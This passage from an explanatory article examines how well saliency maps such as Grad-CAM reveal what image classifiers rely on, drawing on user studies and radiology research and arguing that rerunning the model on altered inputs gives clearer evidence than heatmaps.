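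HiResCAM uses only the activations for the actual image and the gradients of the head, so it can't distinguish these networks. A bright cell over a tag shows that the cell raised the score, but not how the score would change without the tag. People can also deliberately alter a model so that its saliency maps mislead.

The reliable alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will answer the question if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example with ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. It takes that many runs to check many possible changes with a guarantee, but a single run is enough to test one specific change on one image, such as covering the tag with background.

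### Do maps help people judge a model?

Adebayo and colleagues also tested their flawed dog classifiers with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw only the model's predictions. Some were also told in advance about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

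| Participants had | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are medians. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on a property that a person has named, such as stripes. They were the only type of explanation that led people to reject a flawed model, and they did so only after a warning.

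The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed model, so Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the maps were ineffective is slightly too harsh. People with maps gave the flawed model a 3 and the normal model a 4, while people with predictions alone did not rate the flawed model any lower. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating could still go into use.

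Even when maps help, simply showing people the most similar training images may help as much. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues that found attribution maps no more effective than showing those images.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favorable result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already seen the same images once, so practice and memory could explain some or all of the gain. Showing half of the images with maps first would separate the effect of the maps from the effect of repetition. The study also measured how well radiologists diagnose cancer, not how well they notice that a model is wrong. A map that makes doctors trust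 an accurate model could raise their scores without helping them catch its mistakes.

### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often compare heatmaps with the regions that radiologists mark. These comparisons measure localisation, so they have the same weakness as IoU when used to judge an explanation.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, with radiologists on ten conditions. All seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley's news report on the study, *Solving the 'black box'*. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located abnormalities better when the model was more confident.

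The map's coarse grid probably explains part of the gap. If a lump is 10 pixels wide and the map highlights only the correct cell, which is 32 pixels wide, the IoU is about 100/1,024, or 0.10. A radiologist can draw a much tighter outline, but this difference doesn't show whether the model used the lump.

The study concludes that saliency methods have important limitations to overcome before they are reliable enough to explain models in medicine. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants a heatmap to point out disease, but the results are much weaker evidence about whether a heatmap faithfully shows what the model used.

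Gaze data have the same problem. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared Grad-CAM with where radiologists looked on chest radiographs. On one correlation measure, the radiologists agreed with each other at 0.63, and different versions of Grad-CAM agreed with them at 0.19 to 0.44. A baseline drawn from image segmentation scored 0.64, about the same as the radiologists' agreement with each other. If that baseline doesn't use the classifier, as seems likely, then a map can match human gaze without depending on the model.

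Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) used two large public collections of radiology images in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They recommend using a detection or segmentation model to locate abnormalities, since such a model learns that task directly. This is good advice for localisation, but a separate detection model can't explain what a classifier used.

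The results can be even worse in three dimensions. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The network may have relied on something other than the lesion, or the maps may have been too coarse. Covering the lesion and rerunning the network would help distinguish between these explanations.

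A test that changes the image can give clearer evidence. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest radiographs so that a commercial prototype became worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Its area under the curve, a standard measure of this ability, fell by 8.6%, but its saliency maps stayed the same. A doctor could not have told from those maps that the model's performance had changed. The alterations were also hard to see in the images, and experts correctly identified the altered ones less than 44.8% of the time.

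Clinicians who review heatmaps can still find useful leads. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians examined 100 Grad-CAM maps from a network that classifies lung conditions. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, though the sample contained only images that the network had classified correctly. The finding that 9% of the maps visibly highlighted artefacts is more relevant to detecting shortcuts. The network may have classified any of those images correctly by relying on the artefact, and removing the artefact would show whether the network needed it.
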